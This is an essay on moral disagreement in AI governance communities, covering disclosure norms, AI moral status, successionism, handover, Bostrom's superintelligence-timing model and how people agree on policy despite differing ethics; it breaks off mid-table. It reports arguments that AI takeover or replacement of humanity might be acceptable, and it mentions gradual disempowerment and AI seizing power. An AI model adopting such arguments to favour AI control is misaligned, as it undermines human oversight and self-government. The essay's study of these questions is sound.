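# Moral disagreement in AI governance communities, and whether members should state their ethical views

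## The communities, their moral disagreements and the two questions at issue

AI governance is the work of deciding how companies and governments should develop artificial intelligence, what limits they should put on it, and who is responsible for the harm it causes. The people who do this work disagree about ethics as well as policy. Some think an advanced AI system could matter morally for its own sake, as many people believe animals do, while others think only humans matter in that way. Some want humans to run the world indefinitely, while others would accept or even welcome a future in which humans do not. These convictions are underlying ethical views, meaning a person's basic moral commitments, such as who counts morally and what makes a future good. They differ from policy positions, such as whether to back a certain bill, and from forecasts, such as how soon AI systems will do most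 paid work.

An AI governance community is a group of people who research, advise on or campaign about how companies and governments should develop and control AI. Any such group faces two practical questions. Should its members routinely state their underlying ethical views? And does the group do better when its members share those views or when they hold a wider range of them?

### Who the communities are

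Laboratory policy staff work for the companies that build AI systems. They draft positions on regulation, assess risks or study longer-term questions. In *These Parchment Barriers*, for example, Dean Ball describes his Strategic Futures team at OpenAI as a small group asking how to restructure a free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency as AI transforms it.

Think tanks and research nonprofits study policy from outside government and try to persuade the people who make it. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI policy and strategy research* lists the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the RAND Corporation and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) among them. As an example of the influence such work can have, the guide describes how CSET's researchers began studying export controls on AI in 2019, when few policymakers were interested, and later testified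 to Congress on the subject. CSET's founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security.

Academics who write on AI governance come from computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences, and they answer to their disciplines more than to a client. Officials hold public office or work for someone who does. According to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, some of them have formal powers, meaning legal authority over money or rules. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, for instance, controls exports of advanced AI chips. Most think tanks and advocacy groups have only informal influence over people who hold such powers. Campaigners try to persuade legislators and the public through lobbying or open letters.

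The same person may fill several of these roles. Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. He also leads a research centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he gives a series of lectures on the risk of an AI takeover, speaking only for himself.

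Three further communities span these occupations. The AI safety community worries chiefly about losing control of advanced AI and about catastrophe. It is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it has the equivalent of 500 full-time staff in policy, governance and advocacy, spread across 49 organisations, and about 600 in technical work. The AI ethics community focuses mainly on harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit, and on holding companies accountable for them. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them regard AI as a leading priority, and Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has advertised a research fellowship at GovAI. But people can work on AI safety without belonging to the movement, and many effective altruists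 work on other causes.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) compare the safety and ethics communities at length. They interpret the safety agenda, which seeks to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, as mainly utilitarian, and the ethics agenda as concerned with equality or with putting the worst-off first. But they also trace much of the quarrel to a factual disagreement about how likely it is that anyone will build AI agents that humans cannot control. They stress that the two communities overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policy proposals. Their material is largely what members of each side have published, often about the other side, so it is better evidence of the public argument than of what individual members believe.

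### Three kinds of disagreement

If two groups can differ on both values and facts, it helps to be able to tell these differences apart. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of disagreement. In a preference disagreement, people want different things, as when Carla wants to go skiing on a joint holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling. In a descriptive disagreement, people differ over a non-moral fact, as when Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. In a moral disagreement, people differ over what is right or valuable, as when Emma thinks that she and Fred ought to give their holiday money to charity and Fred thinks they have no such obligation. Robinson points out that Emma and Fred might want the holiday equally, and might equally want to take it only if doing so is permissible. They would still disagree, so their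 dispute cannot be a clash of preferences.

Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. When people disagree about facts, Robinson recommends treating each person's opinion as evidence and aiming at the truth, which she calls an epistemic solution. When preferences conflict, there is no truth to find, so the sensible aim is a fair compromise. Moral disagreement is harder because it is unclear which response it calls for. One could seek a compromise, or treat the spread of moral opinion as evidence about which moral claims are true and then hedge. For example, if there is an even chance that giving the money away is obligatory, and failing in the obligation would be much worse than giving needlessly, hedging favours giving. One could also apply a moral theory and largely ignore who believes what, which Robinson calls a moral solution.

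Robinson writes about how a machine should decide when the people it affects disagree, but her distinctions also apply to a committee. A committee that wants a compromise, or wants to treat its members' moral opinions as evidence, has to know what those opinions are, while one that applies a fixed set of principles has less need to ask. So the value of knowing colleagues' ethical views depends partly on what the group means to do with them. Her scheme assumes that moral questions have right and wrong answers. She notes that many people outside moral philosophy doubt this, and to them a moral dispute may look like a dispute over preferences.

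Consider two advisers to a legislature that is debating a bill to give AI systems certain legal protections. Ruth and Martin both advise against it. Ruth opposes the bill because she thinks that AI systems feel nothing; she would protect anything that could suffer. Martin opposes it because he thinks that only humans count. A legislator who sees only the two recommendations will conclude that the advisers agree. Yet good evidence that some AI system suffers would reverse Ruth's advice and leave Martin's where it was. Ruth's reason contains a descriptive claim that research might overturn, whereas what divides her from Martin is a moral question that no laboratory finding would settle. (A third adviser might oppose the bill merely because she would rather spend the session on something else, and her difference with its sponsors would be one of preference.)

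Real opinion seems to divide in a similar way. According to *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI researchers and the US public each remained widely split over what protections AI systems should receive, even when survey respondents were told to assume the systems had subjective experience. Factual and moral disputes can also reinforce each other. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, describes how some people may grow attached to AI systems and come to regard them as conscious while others find the idea absurd, and how this disagreement could become moral and political.

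Statements about AI often mix several kinds of claim. *AI as Normal Technology* is unusually explicit about this, presenting its title claim as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prescription includes keeping humans in control of AI, which a reader could reject while accepting the description and the prediction.

### Moral status

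Ruth and Martin disagree about moral status. A being has moral status, and is called a moral patient, if it matters morally for its own sake. For example, a dog is a moral patient if kicking it wrongs the dog and not only its owner. Some writers call AI systems that might be moral patients "digital minds".

Philosophers and others have proposed several grounds for moral status. The first is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, which is the ground Ruth relies on. Another is agency, which means having desires and goals that others can respect or frustrate. *In which I curate and relate great takes from 80k*, a forum post about an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman, notes that he argues for taking the interests of future AI systems seriously because they will have desires and preferences, without claiming that they will be conscious. Martin's ground is membership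 of the human species, which no AI system could have, whatever it did or felt. An AI system that pursued its own aims but felt nothing would have moral status only on the agency account.

Legal protection is separate from moral status. Companies can own property and sue, but hardly anyone concludes that a company matters for its own sake. A commenter on *The stakes of AI moral status*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that legal personhood is a bundle of rights and matching duties that does not depend on consciousness, but concedes that this theory is more academic than judicial. A legislator could therefore agree with either Ruth or Martin about moral status and still vote for the bill they oppose.

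### Views about the future

Beliefs about who counts combine with beliefs about what makes a future good. Five positions come up repeatedly in AI governance:

- The human-centred view judges the future mainly or wholly by what happens to humans, or holds that humans must keep control of it. Ball calls his own version "human chauvinism" and, in the critical account given by The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he defends it on the ground that humans built society and civilisation.
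- The impartial total view holds that a future is better the more welfare it contains, whoever or whatever has that welfare. Robinson mentions a familiar worry about it: a machine that followed total utilitarianism might push the world's population to its maximum in order to raise the total.
- The person-affecting view holds that a future is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, and in the form that concerns AI governance these are the people already alive. It gives no weight to the happiness of beings who will exist only if someone decides to create them.
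- Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by sufficiently worthy AI would be acceptable or good. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about creating such a "Worthy Successor".
- Handover means that humans give AI systems lasting authority over society's direction while humanity survives. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, discusses plans of this kind and quotes at length the denial by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that he favours one, which formed part of a public dispute in 2026.

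Not everyone fits neatly into one of these five categories. A person may hold both the human-centred and person-affecting views. Someone who holds the impartial total view need not be a successionist, since she may doubt that AI systems have any welfare to count. A successionist also need not want to maximise any single quantity. A reader's comment on *Alignment and succession* gives the example of replacing every human with a copy of one particular AI model.

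Handover also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which AI displaces human labour and decision-making bit by bit. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, describes how humans might lose their say without any clear moment of decision. People might drop out of decisions that machines have automated, or AI systems might in effect join the groups that decide or determine which options humans see. Somebody who rejects handover on principle could still help bring about much the same result through many small, reasonable delegations.

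### Four norms of disclosure

A disclosure norm is a shared expectation about when members of a community should state their underlying ethical views. At least four such norms are possible.

Under silence by default, members discuss policies and forecasts but keep their ethical views to themselves. The rule can be unwritten, as long as raising the subject would seem out of place. *The Silent Consensus*, Ball's essay on OpenAI's website, describes something similar. He claims that many people expect AI to end human primacy, but that they say so only in whispers or, more often, not at all. This is one insider's impression, and it concerns an expectation more than a moral commitment, but it shows how a view could shape a field's work while rarely being debated.

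A community might instead let members state their ethical views or decline to, without losing a job, a grant or their colleagues' good opinion either way. Good opinion is the hardest of these to protect. *A reflection on the posts I have written*, which argues that the preferences of AI systems could have moral worth, says that critics often mistake this unpopular position for a simpler one that they can dismiss more easily. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that Ball found AI policy had become pettier and more tribal during the year, though he acknowledged that this might only be his own experience.

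Under a more demanding norm, people who set agendas or advise officials would be expected to state their ethical views when those views would change their advice. Suppose Martin agrees with Ruth that present AI systems feel nothing. Each would then oppose the bill even on the other's principles, so on a strict reading of this condition neither would have to say anything. The duty would arise once evidence of sentience appeared, or once the legislator asked what might change their minds. On a looser reading, they should state their views at the outset, because a law stays in force after the evidence behind it changes.

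Finally, a community could expect everyone to state their ethical views, from junior analysts to directors. This would suit some jobs poorly. 80,000 Hours notes that White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever their personal positions, so a listener might learn little about what an official will do from her statement of her ethics.

All four norms differ from the familiar disclaimer that an author speaks only for himself, which both Ball and Christiano attach to their work. The disclaimer identifies whose opinion the work expresses, but not the moral commitments behind it. Ball goes further in *These Parchment Barriers*, writing that no amount of scientific or economic progress would justify the loss of long-run individual autonomy. Readers can weigh his proposals in light of this stated ethical view.

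### Why the two questions are separate

The disclosure question is which of these norms a community should adopt. The membership question concerns value diversity, which means differences in members' goals rather than in their knowledge or methods. A lawyer and an engineer who both hold the impartial total view add to a group's range of expertise but not to its value diversity.

The two questions can be answered in any combination. A research institute that recruits only people who share its moral outlook could publish that outlook or never mention it. A coalition of very different members could begin by having each of them explain what they ultimately care about, or they could agree not to discuss it and just bargain over clauses. Learning that a group's members all think alike does not show whether that is a strength or a weakness, and deciding to admit a wider range of people does not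 settle what they should tell one another.

Bristow and colleagues record a complaint about homogeneity from critics on the AI ethics side, who say that the safety community draws on a narrow set of backgrounds and elite universities and therefore overlooks social considerations that others would notice. If every current member disclosed their ethical views, outsiders could check how alike their values are, but this would not bring in anyone new. Some communities also have little control over how varied their members' views are. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns applicants that many of their colleagues in government will have different worldviews. A private institute, by contrast, can select for agreement.

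The answers to the two questions affect each other in practice. A norm of stating ethical views openly may drive away people whose views are unpopular, and so narrow the range of views it was meant to reveal. In a group whose members know they share the same premises, colleagues learn almost nothing from each other's statements of ethics. Such statements are mainly useful to the officials, funders and members of the public who deal with the group.

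## Philosophical argument: how moral premises change which AI futures look good

Two people can agree about everything an AI policy will do and still disagree about whether to adopt it. They may disagree about whether the welfare of AI systems counts, or about how much to care about people in the distant future compared with those alive today. Philosophers and AI researchers have worked out several such positions in detail, and these lead to different judgements about which futures to aim for and how much risk to accept along the way.

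### Which beings count

Carl Shulman's case for counting AI systems morally rests on their preferences. He predicts vast numbers of systems that are smarter than people, that have preferences about the world, and whose lives could go better or worse. He thinks we should have a moral reaction if such beings work against their will or deeply regret existing. He also thinks we could know these things about them while still being confused about consciousness.

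A sceptic can reply that frustrating a desire matters only if someone feels the frustration. A chess program pursues checkmate, yet hardly anyone thinks it wrong to switch it off mid-game. One reader of Shulman's interview suggested that much of the preference account's appeal comes from the suspicion that consciousness does not really exist. The reader objected that someone who cares about others because they are conscious might become less altruistic on discovering this, rather than start caring about desires. Shulman could answer the chess example by saying that a system able to reflect on its life and regret it has preferences of a different kind. He would then have to say which systems have such preferences, and he concedes that our concepts may leave some cases unsettled.

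Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, very tentatively suggest how a society should treat AI systems that have moral status. Under their principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. A companion principle extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Martin, the adviser who thinks that only humans count, would reject both principles, since even a perfect digital copy of a human mind is not a member of the human species.

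Bostrom and Shulman also hold that nobody should make an AI system work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. They recognise that this protection is weak, because a developer could design a system to consent to anything, or copy one unusually compliant system to form an enormous underclass. So they add that we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation. They would also prefer new minds whose wishes do not clash badly with the existing population's, so that a broadly satisfactory arrangement remains possible.

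Copying digital minds would cause trouble for humans too. If a company could mass-produce voters who reliably supported its cause, society would have to restrict either the copying or the principle of one person, one vote. Some digital minds might also be what Bostrom and Shulman call "super-beneficiaries", with stronger interests than any human. Suppose such a mind gained ten times as much welfare as a human from the same supply of electricity. Someone who gave equal weight to all welfare would send it the electricity even if humans went cold as a result.

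This is the most serious worry about extending impartial concern to AI, and Bostrom and Shulman answer it only partly. They note that equal moral status does not require equal treatment in every respect. Parents, for example, may favour their own children while accepting that other children matter just as much. They also allow that society may need to limit the non-discrimination principles to reach a settlement most people can accept. A firm believer in the impartial total view could regard such limits as a political concession, while Martin sees them as the least that society owes to humans.

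### Two futures

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these premises. In future A, 10 billion humans keep control of their society, and each has a welfare of 1. In future B, the same 10 billion humans have handed lasting authority to AI systems, and each has a welfare of 0.8. Future B also contains 1 trillion AI systems, each with a welfare of 0.1 if such systems are moral patients.

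Future A contains 10 billion units of welfare. Future B contains 8 billion units for the humans, plus 100 billion for the AI systems if they count morally. If someone assigns probability *p* to the AI systems counting morally, the expected welfare of B is 8 + 100*p* billion units, which is more than A's when *p* is above 0.02.

| View | Value of A | Value of B | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial total view | 10 | 8 + 100*p* | B once *p* is above 2% |
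| Human-centred view, judging by human welfare | 10 | 8 | A at every credence |
| Human-centred view, with self-government as a constraint | Permissible | Impermissible | A at every credence |
| Person-affecting view | 10 | 8 | A at every credence |

A constraint is a rule that no quantity of welfare can outweigh. Dean Ball, for example, refuses to trade long-run individual autonomy for scientific or economic progress. In the table, both human-centred views favour A. But if handover made humans better off, say by raising human welfare in B to 1.2, people who judge by human welfare alone would switch to B, while those who treat self-government as a constraint would still prefer A.

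The person-affecting row assumes that the 10 billion humans are alive now and that the AI systems do not exist yet. Once the systems are running, they too are particular beings whose lives can go better or worse. Someone who holds a person-affecting view and accepts that the systems are moral patients would then have to count them.

Critics of the total view are likely to find the 2% threshold alarming, because someone who is 97% sure that AI systems do not matter would still have to give up human control for their sake. But the threshold depends heavily on the guess about AI welfare. If each system's welfare were 0.01, the threshold would rise to 20%, and at 0.001 even certainty that the systems matter would not be enough to favor B. If their lives were slightly bad on balance, B would look worse as the credence that they matter rose.

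The credence also depends on both what the systems are like and what matters morally. Suppose that Ruth, the adviser who would protect anything that can suffer, holds the total view. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the systems feel anything, and a 50% chance that they have real preferences but no feelings. As long as she counts only feelings, her *p* is 1% and she favours A. If Shulman persuaded her that there was a 10% chance that preferences are enough to matter morally, her *p* would rise to 6% and she would favour B, although she had learned nothing new about the systems.

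### What would be lost if AI replaced humanity

Effective altruists who want to delay AI often appeal to the total view. The researcher Matthew Barnett reconstructs their argument in two steps. First, even a tiny reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe is worth a long wait, because a catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, whereas faster technological progress would only bring the benefits forward a little. Second, delaying AI would reduce that risk by giving researchers more time to work on safety.

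Barnett thinks the first step does not apply to AI. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to build a flourishing civilisation, but AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity might go on to build one themselves. Someone who holds the impartial total view has no automatic reason to think an AI civilisation would be worth less than ours. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species.

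He accepts that human extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. But people alive today also stand to gain from the medical progress that advanced AI might bring, and many of them will die if that progress comes late. Judged by their interests alone, he thinks, a low risk of extinction could be worth taking. He also grants that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the ground that AI systems will lack consciousness, or that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, would cause immense suffering, but he complains that advocates of delay rarely make those arguments. He bases this complaint on his own reading and conversations, so it is weaker evidence about what advocates believe than about what they write.

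Some of Barnett's readers accepted the charge. One said he simply valued human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argued that AI systems would probably care about different things from us, so their control would make the universe worse by our standards. Barnett replied that an AI civilisation might equally be far better than ours, and that we should suspend judgement because there is so little evidence either way.

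But not knowing whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one can still be a reason to wait. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth twice as much or nothing. Replacing humanity today then has the same expected value as keeping it. If people wait until they know which it is, and make way for AI only in the good case, the expected value is one and a half times as high. This argument for delay is impartial, since it gives no weight to species, but it assumes that humanity would still be willing to make way in the good case and that waiting loses little value.

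Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that we understand consciousness, meaning and value so poorly that replacing humanity might destroy things whose worth nobody has yet grasped.

The philosopher Émile Torres asks why extinction would be bad, and separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children. On further-loss views, the absence of later generations is also bad, perhaps because of the happiness they would have had, or because the art and science that people value would end. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them reject killing as a way to get there.

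Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and would still take strong measures against an AI that threatened to kill everyone. The difficulty is that this view makes the loss of the last 1% of humanity no worse than the loss of any other 1%. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought losing the last 1% was far worse, because it would also destroy the whole future. Further-loss views that count future welfare have the opposite problem. Some of their supporters estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people, which would make the deaths of 8 billion people almost negligible by comparison.

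Torres also shows how the phrase "human extinction" can hide a disagreement. Some philosophers use "human" to cover any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, including artificial ones. Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to last forever and someone who hopes AI will replace us might therefore both sign a petition for a treaty to prevent human extinction.

### Succession, and whose values shape the future

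Barnett's argument shows at most that replacement by AI might not be the worst outcome on the impartial total view. Successionists go further and would accept or welcome replacement. Some compare it to one generation following another. Everyone now alive will die and leave the world to others, and the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's "mind children". The computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that we guide our children and let them grow into their own beings, and that AI will be no different. Others appeal to the history of moral progress. They argue that people once denied full consideration to other races and to animals, and that refusing to value silicon minds could be the same mistake.

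Kulveit replies that most humans want their own children to inherit the future, so succession would in practice require force or trickery. He also accuses successionists of conflating two claims. Even if some form of succession could one day be desirable, perhaps after humanity has become much wiser, it does not follow that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them would be good. Shulman's work gives another reason for doubt. He points out that AI systems that seized power might mistreat other AI systems, so a takeover could be bad for both humans and AIs.

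Even on the total view, replacement is harder to justify than handover. Removing the humans from future B would eliminate 8 billion units of welfare. Even if the AI systems certainly count morally, replacement would be an improvement only if the resources that had kept those humans alive could support at least 80 billion more systems.

Defenders of succession have a good argument against ruling it out in every form. Suppose that in fifty years some people come to know an AI system that they consider kinder and wiser than themselves and, without being forced or tricked, choose it as their heir instead of having children. It is also not enough to say that humans may keep the world simply because they want it, since AI companies, and perhaps AI systems, could use the same reasoning to claim what they want.

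Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionism spreads. He suggests that it relieves the discomfort of people who build AI despite believing it is dangerous, by letting them see themselves as heroes. Even if he is right, this does not show that successionism is false. One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety.

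Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that whoever builds the first very powerful AI should not use it to make today's moral opinions permanent, whether those opinions belong to a company, a nation or humanity as a whole. If the ancient Romans had made their morals permanent, we would consider it a tragedy. The future should be able to become good in ways we have not thought of. One related proposal is to have AI act on what people would want if they knew more and were wiser.

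A critic objected that no procedure for letting values develop is neutral. Moral theories that agree about ordinary life disagree when technology makes it easy to create and destroy people. Someone has to choose how to extend the theories to such cases, and that choice will affect the result. A defender of Soares replied that Soares wants the people who control the AI not to favour their own values over everyone else's, including the values people would come to hold if their moral understanding improved. He does not want a procedure free of human values, so the objection is much weaker against his more modest aim. That aim does not settle the choice between A and B, but by Soares's standard either future would be bad if nobody could ever revise it.

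### Where agreement on policy survives and where it breaks

People who disagree this deeply can still support many of the same policies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will destroy everything of value, including any AI civilisation that might follow ours, and that a safety measure would cut this to 10% with no drawbacks. If 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1, the measure raises expected welfare from 8 billion to 9 billion units. People who also count future generations or AI systems would see an even larger gain. Even a successionist should welcome the measure, because the catastrophe would leave no worthy successors.

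Now suppose that the measure reduces the welfare of people now alive by 15%, perhaps because it delays medical treatments that AI would have made possible. On the person-affecting view it is no longer worthwhile, because expected welfare is 10 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 7.65 billion units with the measure and 8 billion without it. The measure is worthwhile on this view only if it reduces their welfare by less than about 11%.

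Those who also count later generations will accept the larger loss to people alive now if the future is big enough. Let *F* be the welfare, in billions of units, that later generations will enjoy if no catastrophe happens. The measure adds 0.1*F* to their expected welfare and takes 0.35 from people alive now, so it is worthwhile if *F* is more than 3.5, which is equivalent to only 3.5 billion further lives as good as the present ones. Someone with a human-centred view might take either side, depending on whether she counts humans not yet born.

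Barnett's point about asteroids changes this calculation. Suppose the catastrophe is an AI takeover, and the AI systems would go on to create a civilisation with 90% of the value of the future humans would have had. Preventing the takeover then saves only a tenth of that value, and *F* has to exceed 35 before the measure is worthwhile on the total view. If the AI civilisation would be just as valuable as the human one, the measure isn't worthwhile however large *F* is. So two people who hold the total view and agree about the odds of a takeover could still disagree about the same bill, because they disagree about how valuable the AI civilisation would be.

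### A dispute about when to build superintelligence

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) provoked an argument of this kind early that year. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, given that a launch might kill everyone but might also lead to cures for disease and ageing. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and sets aside several topics he calls arcane, including digital minds with moral status. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract that February in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

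His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have on average 40 years left to live. With it, they could keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years success would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33%.

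The 97% figure is a break-even point for life expectancy, and later models in the paper allow for waiting. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people who would have benefited die in the meantime. In the basic version, Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is:

*t\** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

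Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a starting risk of 5%, the formula gives no delay. With 20% the best delay is about eight months, and with 50% it is a little over nine years. At this rate of progress, waiting is worthwhile only until the risk falls to about 19%. After that, another year of safety work saves fewer expected years of life than ordinary deaths take away.

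Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, as does reluctance to gamble with one's life. Giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier one, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so he suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He stresses that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

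For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, the deaths of individuals during the wait matter much less, because later generations can still enjoy the benefits. They care more about the risk that something else destroys civilisation first. Binder (2021) studies this version of the problem in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors should accept larger ones. As Bostrom summarises it, Binder's rule is to wait until the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the level of the background risk.

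The two rules give very different delays for the same forecasts. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and that safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. Suppose also, for illustration, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation in any year before the launch and none afterwards. Under Bostrom's person-affecting formula, the best delay is about eight months. Under Binder's rule, it is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%. The delay also depends on factual estimates. If the other dangers were ten times as great, Binder's delay would shrink to about eight years.

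Bostrom had planned to cover both perspectives. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he left the impersonal analysis, which also counts people who might exist in future, for later work that "might never get done". Many of his critics thought that this omission decided the result. Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that Bostrom's calculation leaves out, such as avoiding the end of the world and living in a world they understand. The paper compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but Kulveit said that the patient's own wishes play no part in the decision to operate. Another commenter argued that people alive today care strongly about the future of humanity, so considering their interests is not the same as adopting a person-affecting view.

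Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a seat in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which several moral theories share influence over a decision, and that it is worth working out what each theory implies. He added that he had written earlier papers from the impersonal perspective, and that governments in practice act more as if they served their present citizens than everyone who might ever live.

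Working through one premise at a time is a reasonable method, and Bostrom states his premise in the abstract. But his critics are right that he leaves it out of his most memorable sentences. He writes that surgery is the appropriate analogy, but that follows from his argument only if one accepts the person-affecting view.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Changing the death rates or the safety forecasts would not meet this objection, because it is about who has the right to take the risk.

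### Holding the forecasts fixed

To test whether a disagreement like this one is moral, we can ask the people involved to accept the same forecasts for the sake of argument and then rank the options again. The dispute was about facts if their rankings now match, and about more than facts if they still differ.

Some of Bostrom's critics dispute his forecasts. One feared that a few powerful people would use obedient AI to enslave everyone else forever, an outcome worse than death that the models leave out. Another wanted him to give more weight to the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait. If he and these critics agreed on probabilities for these outcomes, the same person-affecting method could take them into account. Häggström's objection is moral, because he is concerned for future generations and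 could accept every number in the paper but still want a later launch.

The forecasts have to describe facts without settling moral questions. "These systems will have goals but no feelings" is a suitable forecast, but "These systems will be moral patients" is not, because anyone who accepts it has already taken a side on whether having goals is enough to make something a moral patient.

A difference that survives the test may not be moral either. It could be what Robinson calls a difference of preference. A sick man might hope for an early launch because it is his only chance of a cure, yet admit that imposing the risk on everyone else would be wrong. Asking what he would recommend if he were young and healthy helps to separate his preference from his moral view. People with the same values may also differ in their willingness to gamble. Bostrom notes that few people would stake their lives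 on a coin toss to double the years they have left, but some would.

Matching rankings can also mislead if the participants have considered only one set of forecasts. Ruth and Martin, for example, agree about legal protections for AI systems only while both assume the systems feel nothing.

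## Philosophical argument: agreeing on policy without agreeing on ethics

Ruth and Martin would disagree if someone showed that an AI system could suffer, but until then they can sign the same report. People whose ethics differ can agree on a policy in at least three ways. Each may find support for it in their own moral doctrine. They may agree on the decision without stating their deeper reasons. Or they may bargain, with each side conceding what it cares about less.

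### Consensus, silence and bargaining

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1987) called an agreement an overlapping consensus when each side endorses its terms from within its own doctrine. A Christian may support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian because persecution makes people miserable, and neither regards the rule as a concession. In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1989), he argued that this kind of consensus enables a constitutional government to keep the allegiance of people with very different moral outlooks. Rawls called an arrangement that rests only on the parties' interests a mere modus vivendi. He thought it could not be stable, because it depends on circumstances that happen to suit everyone.

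People with different ethical views could reach an overlapping consensus on banning the use of AI to seize power. Someone with a human-centred view would support the ban to protect human self-government, and someone with the impartial total view might support it because a dictator could make a bad future permanent.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that courts and committees usually make decisions without agreeing on the principles that ultimately justify them. In what he calls an incompletely theorized agreement, people agree only on a decision and a modest explanation for it. One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted them to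 choose sentences for their deterrent effect, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to crime rates. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

Sunstein is interested in people who can agree on a particular case but not on an abstract principle, and he contrasts this with Rawls, who was more interested in the reverse. Sunstein accepts that agreement does not make a decision right. The old criminal sentences might have reflected ignorance or prejudice, which the commission would then have written into its guidelines.

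People can bargain even when they approve of different things. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) studies exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, while her friend Paul worries about global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and both think the deal makes the world better. Direct opponents can trade too. If one colleague is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another is about to give the same amount to a campaign against it, they can both give the money to Oxfam instead.

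Suppose Ruth and Martin lead rival groups arguing over two clauses in a bill. One would fund research into whether AI systems can suffer, and the other would ban AI systems from making final decisions in government. Ruth's group wants the research and opposes the ban because it might one day exclude beings that matter morally. Martin's group wants the ban and considers the research a waste of money. Ruth's group values getting its way on the research at 8 points and on the ban at 2. Martin's group values getting its way on the research at 2 points and on the ban at 8. If they fight, the winner gets its way on both clauses.

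| Outcome | Ruth's group | Martin's group |
|---|---|---|
| They fight, with even chances | 5 | 5 |
| Both clauses pass | 8 | 8 |
| They fight, and Martin's group has an 80% chance | 2 | 8 |
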